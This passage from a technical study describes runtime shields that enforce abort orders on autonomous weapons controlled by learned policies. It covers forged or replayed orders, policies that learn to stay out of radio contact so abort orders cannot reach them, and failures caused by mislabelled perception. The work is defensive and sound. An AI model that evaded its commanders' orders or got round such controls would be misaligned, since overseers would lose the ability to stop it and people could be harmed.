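The shield's proof takes the labels *abort* and *rearm* as given. If an opponent can make either label true, the shield will enforce the opponent's order just as it would the commander's. The usual protection is a message authentication code, a number that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects any message whose code doesn't match.

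A forged rearm order may lead to deaths because it lifts a ban that the commander imposed, while a forged abort order stops an attack that the commander wanted. Rearm orders should therefore face stricter checks than abort orders, even though some genuine rearm orders will fail them.

Suppose headquarters sends each order over two independent links, each of which loses 20% of its messages. The weapon could accept an abort order from either link but require a rearm order from both. In any one step, it would then have a 4% chance of missing a genuine abort order and a 36% chance of missing a genuine rearm order. Headquarters can repeat the rearm order, so missing one only delays rearming.

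What the weapon does when it receives no messages also affects how much a forged abort order matters. If it aborts, an opponent who can jam the link can already stop the attack, and forging an order adds little. If it continues, a forged abort order lets the opponent stop an attack that jamming could not. In both cases, a message that fails its check should count as missed, so that a stream of unreadable messages isn't mistaken for a working link. For recall orders, the place of return should also be fixed before launch, because a forged message that could name the destination could send the weapon wherever the opponent chose.

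A correct code proves who wrote a message but not when. Suppose headquarters sends a rearm order at step 6 and an abort order at step 7. If the abort order arrives at step 8 and the rearm order, on a slower route, at step 10, the latch ends in Free although the last order sent was to abort. An opponent could cause the same result by recording a genuine rearm order and resending it later. Numbering the orders prevents both problems. The label *rearm* should become true only if the order's number is higher than that of every abort order received and the weapon has not used that number before.

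### Drifting out of contact

A shield can enforce every order it receives and still let the policy go where orders rarely arrive. As in the earlier choice between two routes, training favours the one where no abort order arrives. If the weapon continues its mission when it receives no signal, training can favour a route through a valley without reception. The policy can learn this from the higher score alone, without any representation of orders or radios. The shield doesn't block the route because none of its rules cover reception.

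Aborting in silence removes most of this incentive, because a long silence in the valley now ends the attack. The incentive remains for silences too short to trigger the rule. With $n = 5$, a policy that loses contact at $d = 6$ has missed only four messages when it reaches $d = 3$, so it may pass the commit point. Over a whole mission, a policy could miss four out of every five messages without triggering the rule.

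The remedy is to include the state of the link in both the model and the rule. Narasimhan and colleagues do this for a robot controlled by a remote computer over a wireless network. Each state of their model contains the last known state of the system, the actions since then, and the current delay. The delay goes up by one when no message arrives and becomes the age of the message when one does. Rules can then refer to the delay, for example by requiring a minimum distance between two vehicles whenever the delay is above a threshold.

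The shield was tested on a small car that had to follow another at a distance of at least 0.2 metres over congested WiFi. The car broke this rule without the shield, but with it kept an average distance of less than 1.25 metres when the delay was under 100 milliseconds, and about 1.5 metres when the delay rose to around 200. A shield that used only the maximum delay kept the car further back than one that also modelled how delays usually change. Including those changes makes the model much larger, because its size grows exponentially with the maximum delay. For a maximum of three steps in the simulated tasks, the main calculation took about an hour.

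In a weapon, the same method could treat contact as something the policy must preserve, like fuel. The drafter could require the approach to stay where the model predicts reception:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{approach} \rightarrow \mathit{covered}).$$

The shield would then block a turn into the valley before the weapon lost contact, just as it blocks a flight beyond the range of a recall deadline. The label *covered* depends on a reception map, which an opponent can make wrong, and on the weapon's estimate of its own position, which may also be degraded. So the rule cannot replace the check at the commit point.

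The drafter can also limit the total number of missed messages. If each message has an independent 20% chance of being lost, a 1,000-step mission will miss about 200, and the chance of missing more than 250 is below 1 in 10,000. A shield that ends the attack after 250 misses would rarely interfere on a normal link, but after little more than 300 steps it would stop the policy that misses four messages out of five.

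## Perception, large state spaces and groups of weapons

A shield can receive every order on time and still fail because its labels are wrong or because its model is too large to solve. Fixing either problem leaves the other in place. For example, a faster computer can solve a larger model but does not stop a camera system from mislabelling an ambulance.

### The size of the model

Each feature in the model multiplies the number of states. A map of 10,000 cells with 8 headings, 100 fuel levels and 10 temperatures has 80 million states. Dropping temperature reduces this to 8 million. A shield that only enforces the latch on weapon release can drop all four features, leaving the latch's three states however large the battlefield is.

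According to Könighofer and colleagues, current shields can handle billions of states. Even the Atari 2600, an old games console, exceeds this limit, because its 128 bytes of memory can hold $2^{1024}$ different contents, or about $10^{308}$. Pruning is difficult because nobody knows in general which bytes matter to a given rule.

The shield in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) uses no table of states. It copies the current state of the game into an emulator, a program that imitates the console exactly, and plays the game forward a few steps. It then picks the action the policy ranks highest among those that can begin a safe path of that length.

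Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games and tested agents from the best learning algorithms then available. Of these properties, 24 failed for every agent and only 4 held for every agent. In one game, every agent let its gun overheat, although it only had to stop firing for a moment to prevent this. A shield that looked three steps ahead fixed all the violations that the researchers considered simple.

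Looking further ahead takes much more computation. The console allows up to 18 actions per step, so there are up to 5,832 possible paths of three steps and about 1.9 million of five. The shield usually examines far fewer, because it tries the policy's own choice first. But in the bowling game, a throw that misses every pin goes wrong hundreds of frames before the miss, much further ahead than the shield could search. With a five-step shield, one of the two agents tested still failed 26 of the 43 properties in every run.

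Two features of this design are unsuitable for abort orders. When the shield finds no safe path, it carries out the action the policy chose, which under an abort order may be the attack. The shield also needs an exact emulator of its environment, and no such emulator exists for a battlefield.

### Learned world models

Later shields replace the emulator with a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train one on raw screen images from Atari games. At each step, their shield simulates many possible futures under the current policy and calculates the share that break the rule within $n$ steps. If that share is too high, a backup policy trained to avoid violations takes over.

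The shield uses a network called a *safety critic* to estimate the danger beyond the last state of each simulation. Longer simulations would be less accurate because the world model's errors accumulate. In tests on a small set of games, the method produced substantially fewer violations during training than other safety-aware methods.

The guarantee is statistical. To estimate the probability of a breach to within $\epsilon$, and to be wrong about this with probability at most $\delta$, the shield needs

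$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

simulated futures. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 738. An abort rule with a risk limit of 0.001 needs an estimate at least that precise, and $\epsilon = 0.001$ requires 7.4 million simulations for each decision.

The formula also assumes that, in every state, the world model's probabilities for the next step are within $\epsilon/n$ of the true ones. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a horizon of 20 steps, the permitted error is 0.005. Goodall and Belardinelli prove how much data would ensure this accuracy if the probabilities were estimated by counting outcomes. For an environment with only 1,000 states and three actions, their bound is about 470 billion trials of each action in each state. The bound is surely very loose, but no comparable bound covers the neural network they use. They acknowledge that their method gives up the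 strict guarantees of classical shielding.

Newer versions make the assumptions more explicit. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends the approach beyond discrete games. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. *RECREG* has three modes. If the true transition probabilities are known, it guarantees safety from the start of training. If it has to estimate them from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, the guarantee applies only once learning has converged. Its version for large environments uses a world model, and the guarantee holds only if that model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 1% chance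 happen 1% of the time.

When engineers know the equations of motion, they can avoid both tables and simulations. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, generate shields that are only a few lines of code. Their example for a quadcopter reads its attitude angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, and computes a command that a formal check has shown to be safe:

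$$\kappa = -0.48\eta - 1.29\omega.$$

If the policy's command differs from $\kappa$ by more than 0.59, the shield uses $\kappa$ instead. Across eight control systems, these shields corrected every unsafe command. Compared with the previous best method, they reduced time overhead by a factor of 2.2 and memory use by a factor of 3.9, and intervened about a third less often. A program this short is easy to inspect, which makes the method attractive for steering a weapon. But its input is two numbers from a motion sensor, which are much simpler than a camera image, and an ambulance cannot be defined by a set of equations.

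### What the shield has to recognise

A shield that uses a world model still needs labels. Goodall and Belardinelli assume an expert has labelled states as safe or unsafe. Even with very simple graphics on a screen of 210 by 160 pixels, Giacobbe and colleagues had to write some of their labels as programs that check pixel colours, and they describe these labels as the most prone to mistakes.

Abort orders differ greatly in how much recognition they require.

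| Order | What the shield must know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use force | Whether the order is in force | A missing or forged message |
| Do not use force in this district | Also the weapon's position, and where the effects will fall | An error in either position |
| Do not engage ambulances | Also what kind of object the target is | A missed, hidden or unfamiliar ambulance |

Enforcing a total no-engage order requires only receiving the message and controlling the release command. The other two orders depend on perception, which the proof about the shield does not cover.

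Suppose a classifier misses 2% of ambulances. If the policy selects an attack on an ambulance on 1,000 separate occasions, a perfect shield blocks about 980 of the attacks and allows the other 20. The shield satisfies its formal rule in all 1,000 cases because the rule refers to the classifier's label and not to the vehicle, so further proofs about the shield cannot reduce the number of attacks it allows.

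Repeated attempts make this worse. If the shield checks each camera image afresh, the policy can propose the same attack again at the next step. With independent errors, the chance that at least one of 50 images misses the ambulance is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The remedy is to make the label a latch too:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{protected}_i \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{release}_i\;\mathsf{W}\;\mathit{cleared}_i)).$$

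Once object $i$ has been identified as protected in any image, the weapon may not release against it until a stricter check, such as a decision by a person, clears it. This requires the weapon to track each object's identity. If it loses sight of an ambulance behind a building and treats it as a new vehicle when it reappears, the restriction no longer applies.

Requiring the classifier to find no ambulance in several consecutive images helps less than it would if errors were independent, because consecutive images are nearly identical and their errors tend to coincide. With a 2% miss rate and independent errors, the classifier would miss an ambulance in all three of three images only 8 times in a million. But if half of the 2% are vehicles that it never recognises from the side in view, no number of images from that side brings the rate below 1%.

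### Treating doubt as protection

The simplest response to an unreliable classifier is to protect anything it is unsure about. Most classifiers output a score, and the designer chooses the score above which an object counts as an ambulance. Suppose that lowering this threshold reduces the share of missed ambulances from 2% to 0.2%, but raises the share of other vehicles wrongly protected from 1% to 15%. In a district with 1,000 other vehicles, 150 would then be wrongly protected instead of 10. This is usually the better kind of error for a no-engage order, since wrongly protecting a vehicle prevents an attack, while missing an ambulance may lead to the deaths of the people inside.

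This guarantees only that the weapon holds fire when the classifier's output is uncertain. A classifier can also be wrong with high confidence, for instance about a type of ambulance absent from its training images. The earlier rule, which permits release only when a label such as *clear* is positively true, has the same limit.

Position errors are easier to handle because engineers can often bound them. If the estimated point of impact may be wrong by up to 60 metres north or south and 60 metres east or west, the shield can add a 60-metre strip around a protected district. A district one kilometre square becomes 1.12 kilometres square, about 25% larger in area. The guarantee is absolute again as long as the error stays within the bound.

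### Tracking every possible state

Shields for partially observable environments extend the idea of a safety margin to any kind of hidden information. The method that Carr and colleagues use keeps a set $B$ of all the states the agent might be in. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new set is

$$B' = \{\, s' : O(z \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\},$$

where $O(z \mid s')$ is the probability of observing $z$ in state $s'$. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, the new set is still one from which it can keep the rule.

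Suppose an abort order is in force in the approach example and the distance sensor may be wrong by one step in either direction. A reading of 5 means that $d$ is 4, 5 or 6. The agent may close once more, because $d$ will then be 3, 4 or 5 and it can still turn. If the next reading is 4, all three distances remain possible, including 3, so the agent must turn. If the next reading is 5, the sensor error alone would allow a distance of 6, but the agent's history rules it out. That leaves 4 and 5, so the agent may close once more.

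The agent can also act to shrink the set of possible states. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, a robot that cannot see its pursuer can scan the whole board instead of moving. It did so when the shield had blocked two directions because the pursuer might be there. A weapon could similarly observe a target again before attacking if the target's label is doubtful.

The calculation depends only on which transitions and observations are possible, not on how likely they are. A conservative model is enough for a rule about what to avoid, such as a no-engage order. A rule that also includes a goal to reach, such as a recall, needs the exact set of possible transitions, because the shield could otherwise rely on a route home that does not exist.

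Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the set of states they might be in, but no shield. This helped the agents learn but did not make them safe, since an agent that knows where it might be can still take risks. The shields took a few minutes to compute for each of the small grid tasks. The number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, and even the 23-state approach game has about 8 million.

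This method is too strict when the classifier is unreliable. If the classifier can miss an ambulance, the observation "not an ambulance" doesn't rule one out. "Ambulance" therefore stays in the set of possibilities however many clear images the weapon collects. The guarantee is absolute, but only because the shield blocks every attack. Only information that could never come from an ambulance can remove it from the set, and a camera rarely provides that.

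### Weighting actions by their safety

Probabilistic logic shields use the classifier's uncertainty directly. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, combine neural sensors with a short logic program. In their example of a car, the sensors put the chance of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, and a rule gives accelerating towards an obstacle a 0.9 chance of a crash. The probability that accelerating is safe is then $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. The shield uses such numbers to adjust the policy's own probabilities:

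$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\mathit{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b P(\mathit{safe} \mid s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

Yang and colleagues prove that the adjusted policy is at least as safe as the original, according to the shield's estimates. This guarantee is weak for a no-engage order. Suppose a policy releases a weapon with probability 0.9 and otherwise holds fire, which is always safe. The table shows how the shield adjusts this policy as the classifier's estimated probability that the target is an ambulance rises.

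| Probability that the target is an ambulance | Probability of release with the shield |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |

Even when the target is 90% likely to be an ambulance, the weapon attacks almost half the time. A policy that always releases would attack whenever that probability is below 1, because the formula has no other action to shift probability to. Yang and colleagues add a training penalty for unsafe policies, which should make such behaviour rarer but does not rule it out. For protected objects, the drafter needs to set a fixed probability above which the shield always blocks release.

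The experiments show that shields work better when they take sensor uncertainty into account. A conventional shield has to round each sensor reading to 0 or 1, so it treats a hazard with a probability of 0.4 as absent. Yang and colleagues compared conventional and probabilistic shields in two grid games and a car-racing game, with sensors that were more than 99% accurate. During 600,000 training steps, the probabilistic shield led to 24.5% fewer violations than the conventional one and 51.3% fewer than no shield. The improvement is substantial, but about half of the violations that occurred without a shield remained.

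In the racing game, the conventional shield caused 18% more violations than having no shield, even when the sensors made no errors. The sensors reported where the grass was but not how fast the car was going, so the shield intervened too late. Accurate sensor data is not enough if it leaves out information needed to enforce the rule.

Looking further ahead improves safety but soon becomes impractical. In the game of collecting stars while avoiding moving ghosts, the logic program grew as follows.

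| Steps ahead | Sensors | Size of the compiled program | Time to evaluate it | Violations (normalized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 seconds | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 seconds | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 seconds | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 seconds | Not tested |

A later paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), notes that specifying future steps exactly in such a program may also be cumbersome. One future step is enough when the weapon can stop a release at the last moment, but usually not when it has to turn away before a commit point.

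### Small drones with degraded satellite navigation

The methods described so far restrict the policy's actions without changing its input. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested whether it is better to correct the input. They simulated about 65 small delivery drones per run on crossing and merging routes. A learned policy kept the drones apart by making each one speed up, slow down or hold its speed. A near mid-air collision was defined as two drones coming within 100 metres of each other.

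The navigation error was adversarial and could shift reported positions by up to 60 metres along each axis and speeds by up to 2 metres per second, always in the direction that hid danger. Both safety filters first computed the most dangerous positions and speeds consistent with the reported ones.

The *action filter* then scored the situation with a formula called a barrier function:

$$h = \lVert r \rVert^2 - D^2 + \alpha\, r^{\top} v,$$

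where $r$ is the position of one drone relative to the other, $v$ is their relative velocity, $D$ is 100 metres and $\alpha$ sets how much the closing speed counts. The score falls as two drones approach each other. The filter allowed an action only if the score would shrink by no more than 20% in the next second, and otherwise substituted the nearest action that met this condition.

The *observation filter* gave the policy the most dangerous positions and speeds as if they were the real ones, and left the decision to the policy.

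The action filter made almost no difference to safety, even when it overrode nearly every decision at its most cautious setting and with little degradation. The observation filter reduced near mid-air collisions by 90% on average. The table gives the number per run, with the filter assuming a degradation of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Actual degradation | Policy alone | With observation filter |
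|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

With good navigation, the filter quadrupled near mid-air collisions, because the policy reacted to dangers that weren't there. The designer also has to guess the degradation reasonably well. When the filter was designed for a level of only 0.1, its benefit largely disappeared once the true level reached 0.25. Zongo and Wei assumed that headings were accurate, and they warn that an opponent who could falsify those as well could defeat the filter.

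They attribute the difference to the policy's training, in which it had learned manoeuvres that take several steps. The barrier function looked only one step ahead and interrupted these manoeuvres.

That explanation limits how far the result applies to abort orders. The observation filter works because the policy has already learned to avoid collisions and lacks only accurate information about danger. A policy trained to hit targets has not learned to obey orders. Information that a vehicle is probably an ambulance has no effect unless the policy was trained to spare ambulances, and a target that appears closer than it is may prompt an earlier attack.

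The action filter's failure also does not count against a ban on release, because blocking a release takes one step and interrupts no manoeuvre that anyone wants the weapon to complete. Zongo and Wei note that only action filtering offers a guarantee independent of the policy, which may justify it where regulators require proof. A shield computed from a winning region also looks further ahead than their barrier function, although nobody has tested one on this task.

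The lesson does apply to a recall through busy airspace. If the shield keeps overriding the policy's speed to meet a deadline, it may disrupt the policy's collision avoidance. A reasonable design would give cautious position estimates to both the shield and the policy, leave ordinary steering to the policy, and keep the ban on release as an absolute limit on the policy's actions.

### Groups of weapons

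A shield for a group has to deal with both problems, because each added weapon multiplies the number of states and each weapon has only part of the information. On a map of 10,000 cells, two weapons have 100 million combinations of positions, three have a trillion, and ten have $10^{40}$. Current methods already can't handle the number for three.

Könighofer and colleagues also note that when each member of a group acts on its own information, most verification problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case. Researchers have nevertheless built centralized and decentralized shields for groups. A centralized shield needs a working link to every weapon. In a decentralized design, each weapon has its own shield and must rely on what it can observe or receive.

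Some group rules split into a separate rule for each weapon. A total no-engage order for ten weapons splits into ten rules, because no weapon can release another's munition. Ten three-state latches enforce it, so there is no need to compute the $3^{10}$ (59,049) combined states. The approach example also splits if the agents are far enough apart, and ten separate games of 23 states each then replace a joint game of about 41 trillion states.

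Collision avoidance doesn't split up this way. In Zongo and Wei's simulation, each drone's action filter predicted the effect of changing that drone's speed by assuming the other drone's speed stayed constant. If two drones are the same distance from a crossing, each filter might predict that slowing down will prevent a collision, but if both slow down equally, they still arrive together.

The usual solution is to add rules that make the separate shields compatible. For example, each weapon could have its own corridor and a shield that keeps it inside. If every shield works, no two weapons can collide, and each shield needs only a model of its own corridor. This is called *compositional* reasoning, because the guarantee for the group follows from the guarantees for its members. One drawback is that a weapon may not use another's corridor even when it is empty. The guarantee also fails for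 any weapon near one that has left its corridor because of damage.

Recalls can be divided in the same way. Suppose ten weapons share one landing site, which can take one weapon per step, and all must land within 20 steps of a recall. If each shield enforced only the 20-step deadline, all ten weapons could be 20 cells away when the order came, and only one could land in time. Giving each weapon its own landing slot, from step 11 to step 20, solves this. The weapon with the slot at step 11 may fly at most 11 cells from the landing site, and the one with the slot at step 20 may fly up to 20. Each shield can then enforce its own weapon's deadline without tracking the other weapons, provided that weapons that arrive early can wait.

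### When an order reaches only some members

Radio losses affect a group more than a single weapon. If each of ten weapons independently has an 80% chance of receiving a message, the chance that all ten receive it is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Sending the order five times raises this to 99.7%, but a hill or a jammer may cut off several weapons for much longer than the five transmissions take.

Members of a group that receive an abort order can pass it on to the others. A relayed message should contain the headquarters' original order, with its number and authentication code, so that a faulty weapon cannot invent an order. Relaying suits abort orders better than rearm orders, for the same reason that abort orders should face lighter checks.

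The group also has no single commit point. If an order arrives when one agent is at $d = 2$ and nine are at $d = 6$, it stops nine of the ten attacks. A commander who wants to stop all ten must decide before the leading agent passes $d = 3$.

A partly received order can be more dangerous than one that everybody misses. Suppose that one weapon marks a target and another releases a munition that steers towards the mark. If an abort order reaches only the first weapon and it stops marking, the munition may land somewhere nobody chose. A rule can tie the release to a recent confirmation from the marking weapon:

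$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{release}_2 \rightarrow \mathit{confirmed}_1).$$

Here $\mathit{confirmed}_1$ is true if the first weapon has just reported that it is marking the target and has received no abort order. This condition prevents releases once the first weapon has received the order, except during the delay before its reports show this. It does not affect a munition already in flight, so the drafter must decide in advance whether the first weapon should then keep marking the target, stop, or move the mark to a place already chosen as safe.

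If the link may lose any message, no exchange of messages can guarantee that all members act alike, a result known as the two generals problem. The drafter should therefore check what happens for every subset of members that might receive the order. Ten weapons with different roles have 1,024 subsets. If the weapons are interchangeable and far enough apart not to affect one another, only the number that received the order matters, which leaves 11 cases.

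## Installing the shield in a weapon: isolation, flight tests and official requirements

Proofs about a shield cover its table of allowed actions, not the wiring and software that connect the table to a weapon. A proof protects people only if every release and steering command passes through the shield. The shield must also run where the policy cannot alter it, respond in time, enter a state its designers chose if it fails, and accept changes only from authorised people.

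Computer security specialists have called such a component a *reference monitor* since the 1970s. It checks every use of a protected resource, resists tampering, and is small enough to verify.

### The command path

Putting the shield in series between the policy's computer and the release mechanism, so that the mechanism responds only to commands from the shield, is safer than connecting the computer directly to the mechanism and having the shield send a "stop" message when it detects a forbidden release. If a "stop" message is late or lost, the release goes ahead, whereas a message lost in the series arrangement prevents the release. Release commands from every other source, including a remote operator and technicians' test equipment, must also pass through the shield. If the weapon is itself the munition, its steering commands must pass through the shield too.

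The shield should have its own processor, or at least memory that the hardware protects from the policy. This separation is practical because a shield treats the policy as a black box. Shi and colleagues point out that a shield can even guard a policy whose vendor refuses to disclose the network's parameters.

The shield's labels are harder to separate from the policy. If the shield gets the label "inside the permitted zone" from a network trained together with the policy, each retraining may change what the label means. The shield therefore needs its own source for every label an abort order depends on. For a total no-engage order, that source is just the radio receiver and the check on the order's authenticity.

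This separation protects against ordinary mistakes as well as malice. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists coding errors and human error among the possible causes of failure, along with cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain.

### Deadlines, failures and restarts

A shield has to answer within one step of the control loop. If $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, then

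$$t_{\text{labels}} + t_{\text{shield}} + t_{\text{command}} \le \Delta t$$

must hold in every step. With a step of 100 milliseconds, 20 for reading the labels and 30 for carrying out the command, the shield has 50 left. A shield that usually takes 5 milliseconds but occasionally takes 60 does not meet the limit, however good its average is.

Simple shields make this easier to guarantee. The quadcopter shield by Shi and colleagues evaluates one linear formula and makes one comparison. A shield from the earlier method they set out to improve predicts the next state and then evaluates a polynomial with 15 terms. Both take a fixed number of operations, so engineers can calculate their maximum running time. That is much harder for a shield that searches possible futures until it finds a safe one. Shi and colleagues warn that an inefficient shield can degrade or crash the system it is supposed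 to protect, particularly on drones with little memory.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the shield fails. They usually add a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that monitors a regular signal from the shield and withdraws permission to release if the signal stops. Steering is harder to handle, because a failed shield cannot compute which fallback action is safe. The best available choice is probably a short, separately tested manoeuvre away from the target, which the watchdog can start without the shield.

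An in-flight restart of the shield's processor is more dangerous than a complete failure. The latch for abort orders starts in Free, which is correct at launch, but if it returns to Free after a restart, every order the weapon has received is lost. After a restart, the latch should therefore begin in Held and stay there until a rearm order arrives. The highest order number received so far must also survive the restart, or the weapon might accept an old rearm order as new.

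### Who may change the shield

Developers will probably retrain the policy much more often than they revise the abort rule, so it makes sense to keep the policy and the shield in separate software packages with separate approvals. That way, a routine policy update cannot change the shield. A new policy may still require a review of the shield, for example if it can issue a command not yet classified as a release or a non-release.

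According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon rule that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires people to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. An abort shield would surely count as such a function. The advocacy group Article 36 (2025) wants international rules to include the broader principle that nobody should allow a weapon system to change without meaningful human control.

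### What engineers can verify

Each requirement calls for a different kind of evidence.

| What must hold | How engineers can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The program gives the right answer | Code proof, or a test of every case | Whether the rule, model and labels are right |
| No command bypasses the shield | Inspection of the wiring and software | Connections that someone adds later |
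| The answer always comes in time | Analysis of the worst-case running time | Faults in the processor |
| A failure leads to the chosen state | Fault injection | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
| Only authorised people change it | Comparison with a signed copy before launch | Authorised changes that are wrong |

Testers can check every case for the latch. It has three states and three true-or-false inputs (abort, rearm and release), so there are only $3 \times 2^3 = 24$ cases.

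For a larger shield, engineers don't have to trust the complicated software that solved the game. A much smaller program can go through the finished table once and check the conditions that Alshiekh and colleagues' correctness proof depends on: the game starts in the winning region, every state in that region is safe, and the shield always has an action available and never allows one that leaves the region. A table that passes is correct relative to its model, even if the solver had a bug. The check does not establish minimal interference, because it could miss a bug that removed some safe states from the region. Engineers still have to prove that the compiled program on the weapon looks up the right row.

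In fault injection, testers deliberately cause failures, such as a power cut or a corrupted memory cell, and observe the result. Fault injection is the natural way to test the watchdog and the restart rule. Like test flights, it can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain.

Logs provide evidence from real use. For every step, the shield should record the time, the labels, its state, the proposed action and the action it passed on. Investigators can feed this record into a copy of the shield and check that it makes the same decisions. They should also compare the log with a separate counter on the release mechanism, because the log cannot show commands that bypass the shield. If the counter shows three releases and the log shows two, a command reached the mechanism without going through the shield.

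### Ronald Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for an enforcement layer on a weapon, the ethical governor, is older than shielded reinforcement learning. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed it in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army and named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

The governor sits between a robot's controller and its weapons and checks every proposed use of lethal force. Some of its constraints are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Others are obligations, which come from the mission. It permits force only if

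$$\Big(\bigwedge_i \neg\,\mathit{forbidden}_i\Big) \;\wedge\; \Big(\bigvee_j \mathit{obliged}_j\Big),$$

meaning that no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Without an obligation, the robot holds fire, even if nothing forbids the attack. If force passes this test, the governor looks for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm to civilians in proportion. A companion program, the responsibility advisor, asks the operator to accept responsibility explicitly before the mission.

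In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues reported tests of the governor in a computer simulation of an uncrewed aircraft. In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries were on its list of protected places. The tests demonstrated the governor's reasoning, but they largely took the identification of people and buildings as given.

Critics focused on that assumption. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected that no sensor or vision system could reliably tell civilians from combatants, so the governor would apply sound rules to unreliable information. Others doubted that software could judge proportionality, which involves comparing military advantage with human lives. Arkin replied that a robot need only perform better than human soldiers, who sometimes commit atrocities out of fear or anger. He expected such systems to work only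 in narrow circumstances at first, and he supported a moratorium on their use until they met that standard.

His reply sets a reasonable test for the laws of war in general, but it does not answer Sharkey's objection to the governor, because a system that cannot recognise civilians will fail the test. A total no-engage order avoids both criticisms because it requires neither target recognition nor a judgement of proportionality.

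The governor's main weakness compared with a shield is that it checks a use of force only when the robot proposes it. It has no winning region, so it cannot detect that a missile must turn now because it will be unable to turn later. Arkin also designed it for conventional robot controllers, not for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Its requirement for a positive obligation is still worth copying because it makes holding fire the default.

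### Flight tests on a modified F-16

Evidence from real aircraft comes from systems that override a pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an established example, automatic ground-collision avoidance, which monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. If the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. This matters because flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, and a pilot can lose consciousness under high acceleration.

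Singletary and colleagues' own system, Guardrails, is a newer design that shares control with the pilot instead of taking over. In September 2024 they tested it at Edwards Air Force Base in California on the VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified for experiments with automatic flight. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A control barrier function, like the one in Zongo and Wei's drone filter, scores each state, and the controller keeps the score from falling below zero.

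Guardrails computes the score by simulating an escape. Let $h(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, such as the height above a minimum altitude. Let $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ be the state that the aircraft would reach after $\theta$ seconds of a fixed backup manoeuvre, which in these tests was a level turn of 180 degrees. The score is

$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{\, h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\; \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big) \Big\}.$$

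It is the smallest margin at any point during the manoeuvre, including a final check $h_b$ that the aircraft ends in a state from which it can stay safe. The system then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\,h_I\}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the backup manoeuvre has a weight of 5% when the score is 3 and 37% when it is 1. When the score reaches zero, the backup has full control.

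The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling and later to descend through a floor, and the aircraft stayed between them. In a geofence test, Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary. The pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds, and Guardrails reduced them to much smaller ones. The longest test they describe combined a geofence, an altitude floor and limits on acceleration, and the pilot repeatedly tried to break these limits for ten minutes.

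Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the acceleration that the pilot felt, which was supposed to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, went outside those limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept the *commanded* acceleration within the limits every time, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed. An abort shield has the same limitation, because it controls only what the weapon commands.

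The model treated the aircraft as a single point and left out wind. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on this model, but cite work on other robots to argue that such simplifications can still give practical assurance. The aircraft also bounced up and down near the altitude limits as control alternated between the pilot and the backup. A more forceful backup would have reduced the bouncing, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more authority.

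### From flight limits to abort orders

Guardrails solves a different problem from a shield computed from temporal logic.

| | Shield from temporal logic | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Can depend on past events, such as an earlier order | A limit on the aircraft's present state |
| Model | Finite, with an environment that makes the worst permitted move | Equations of motion, with no wind or opponent |
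| Safe region | Every state from which some strategy keeps the rule | States from which one chosen manoeuvre keeps it |
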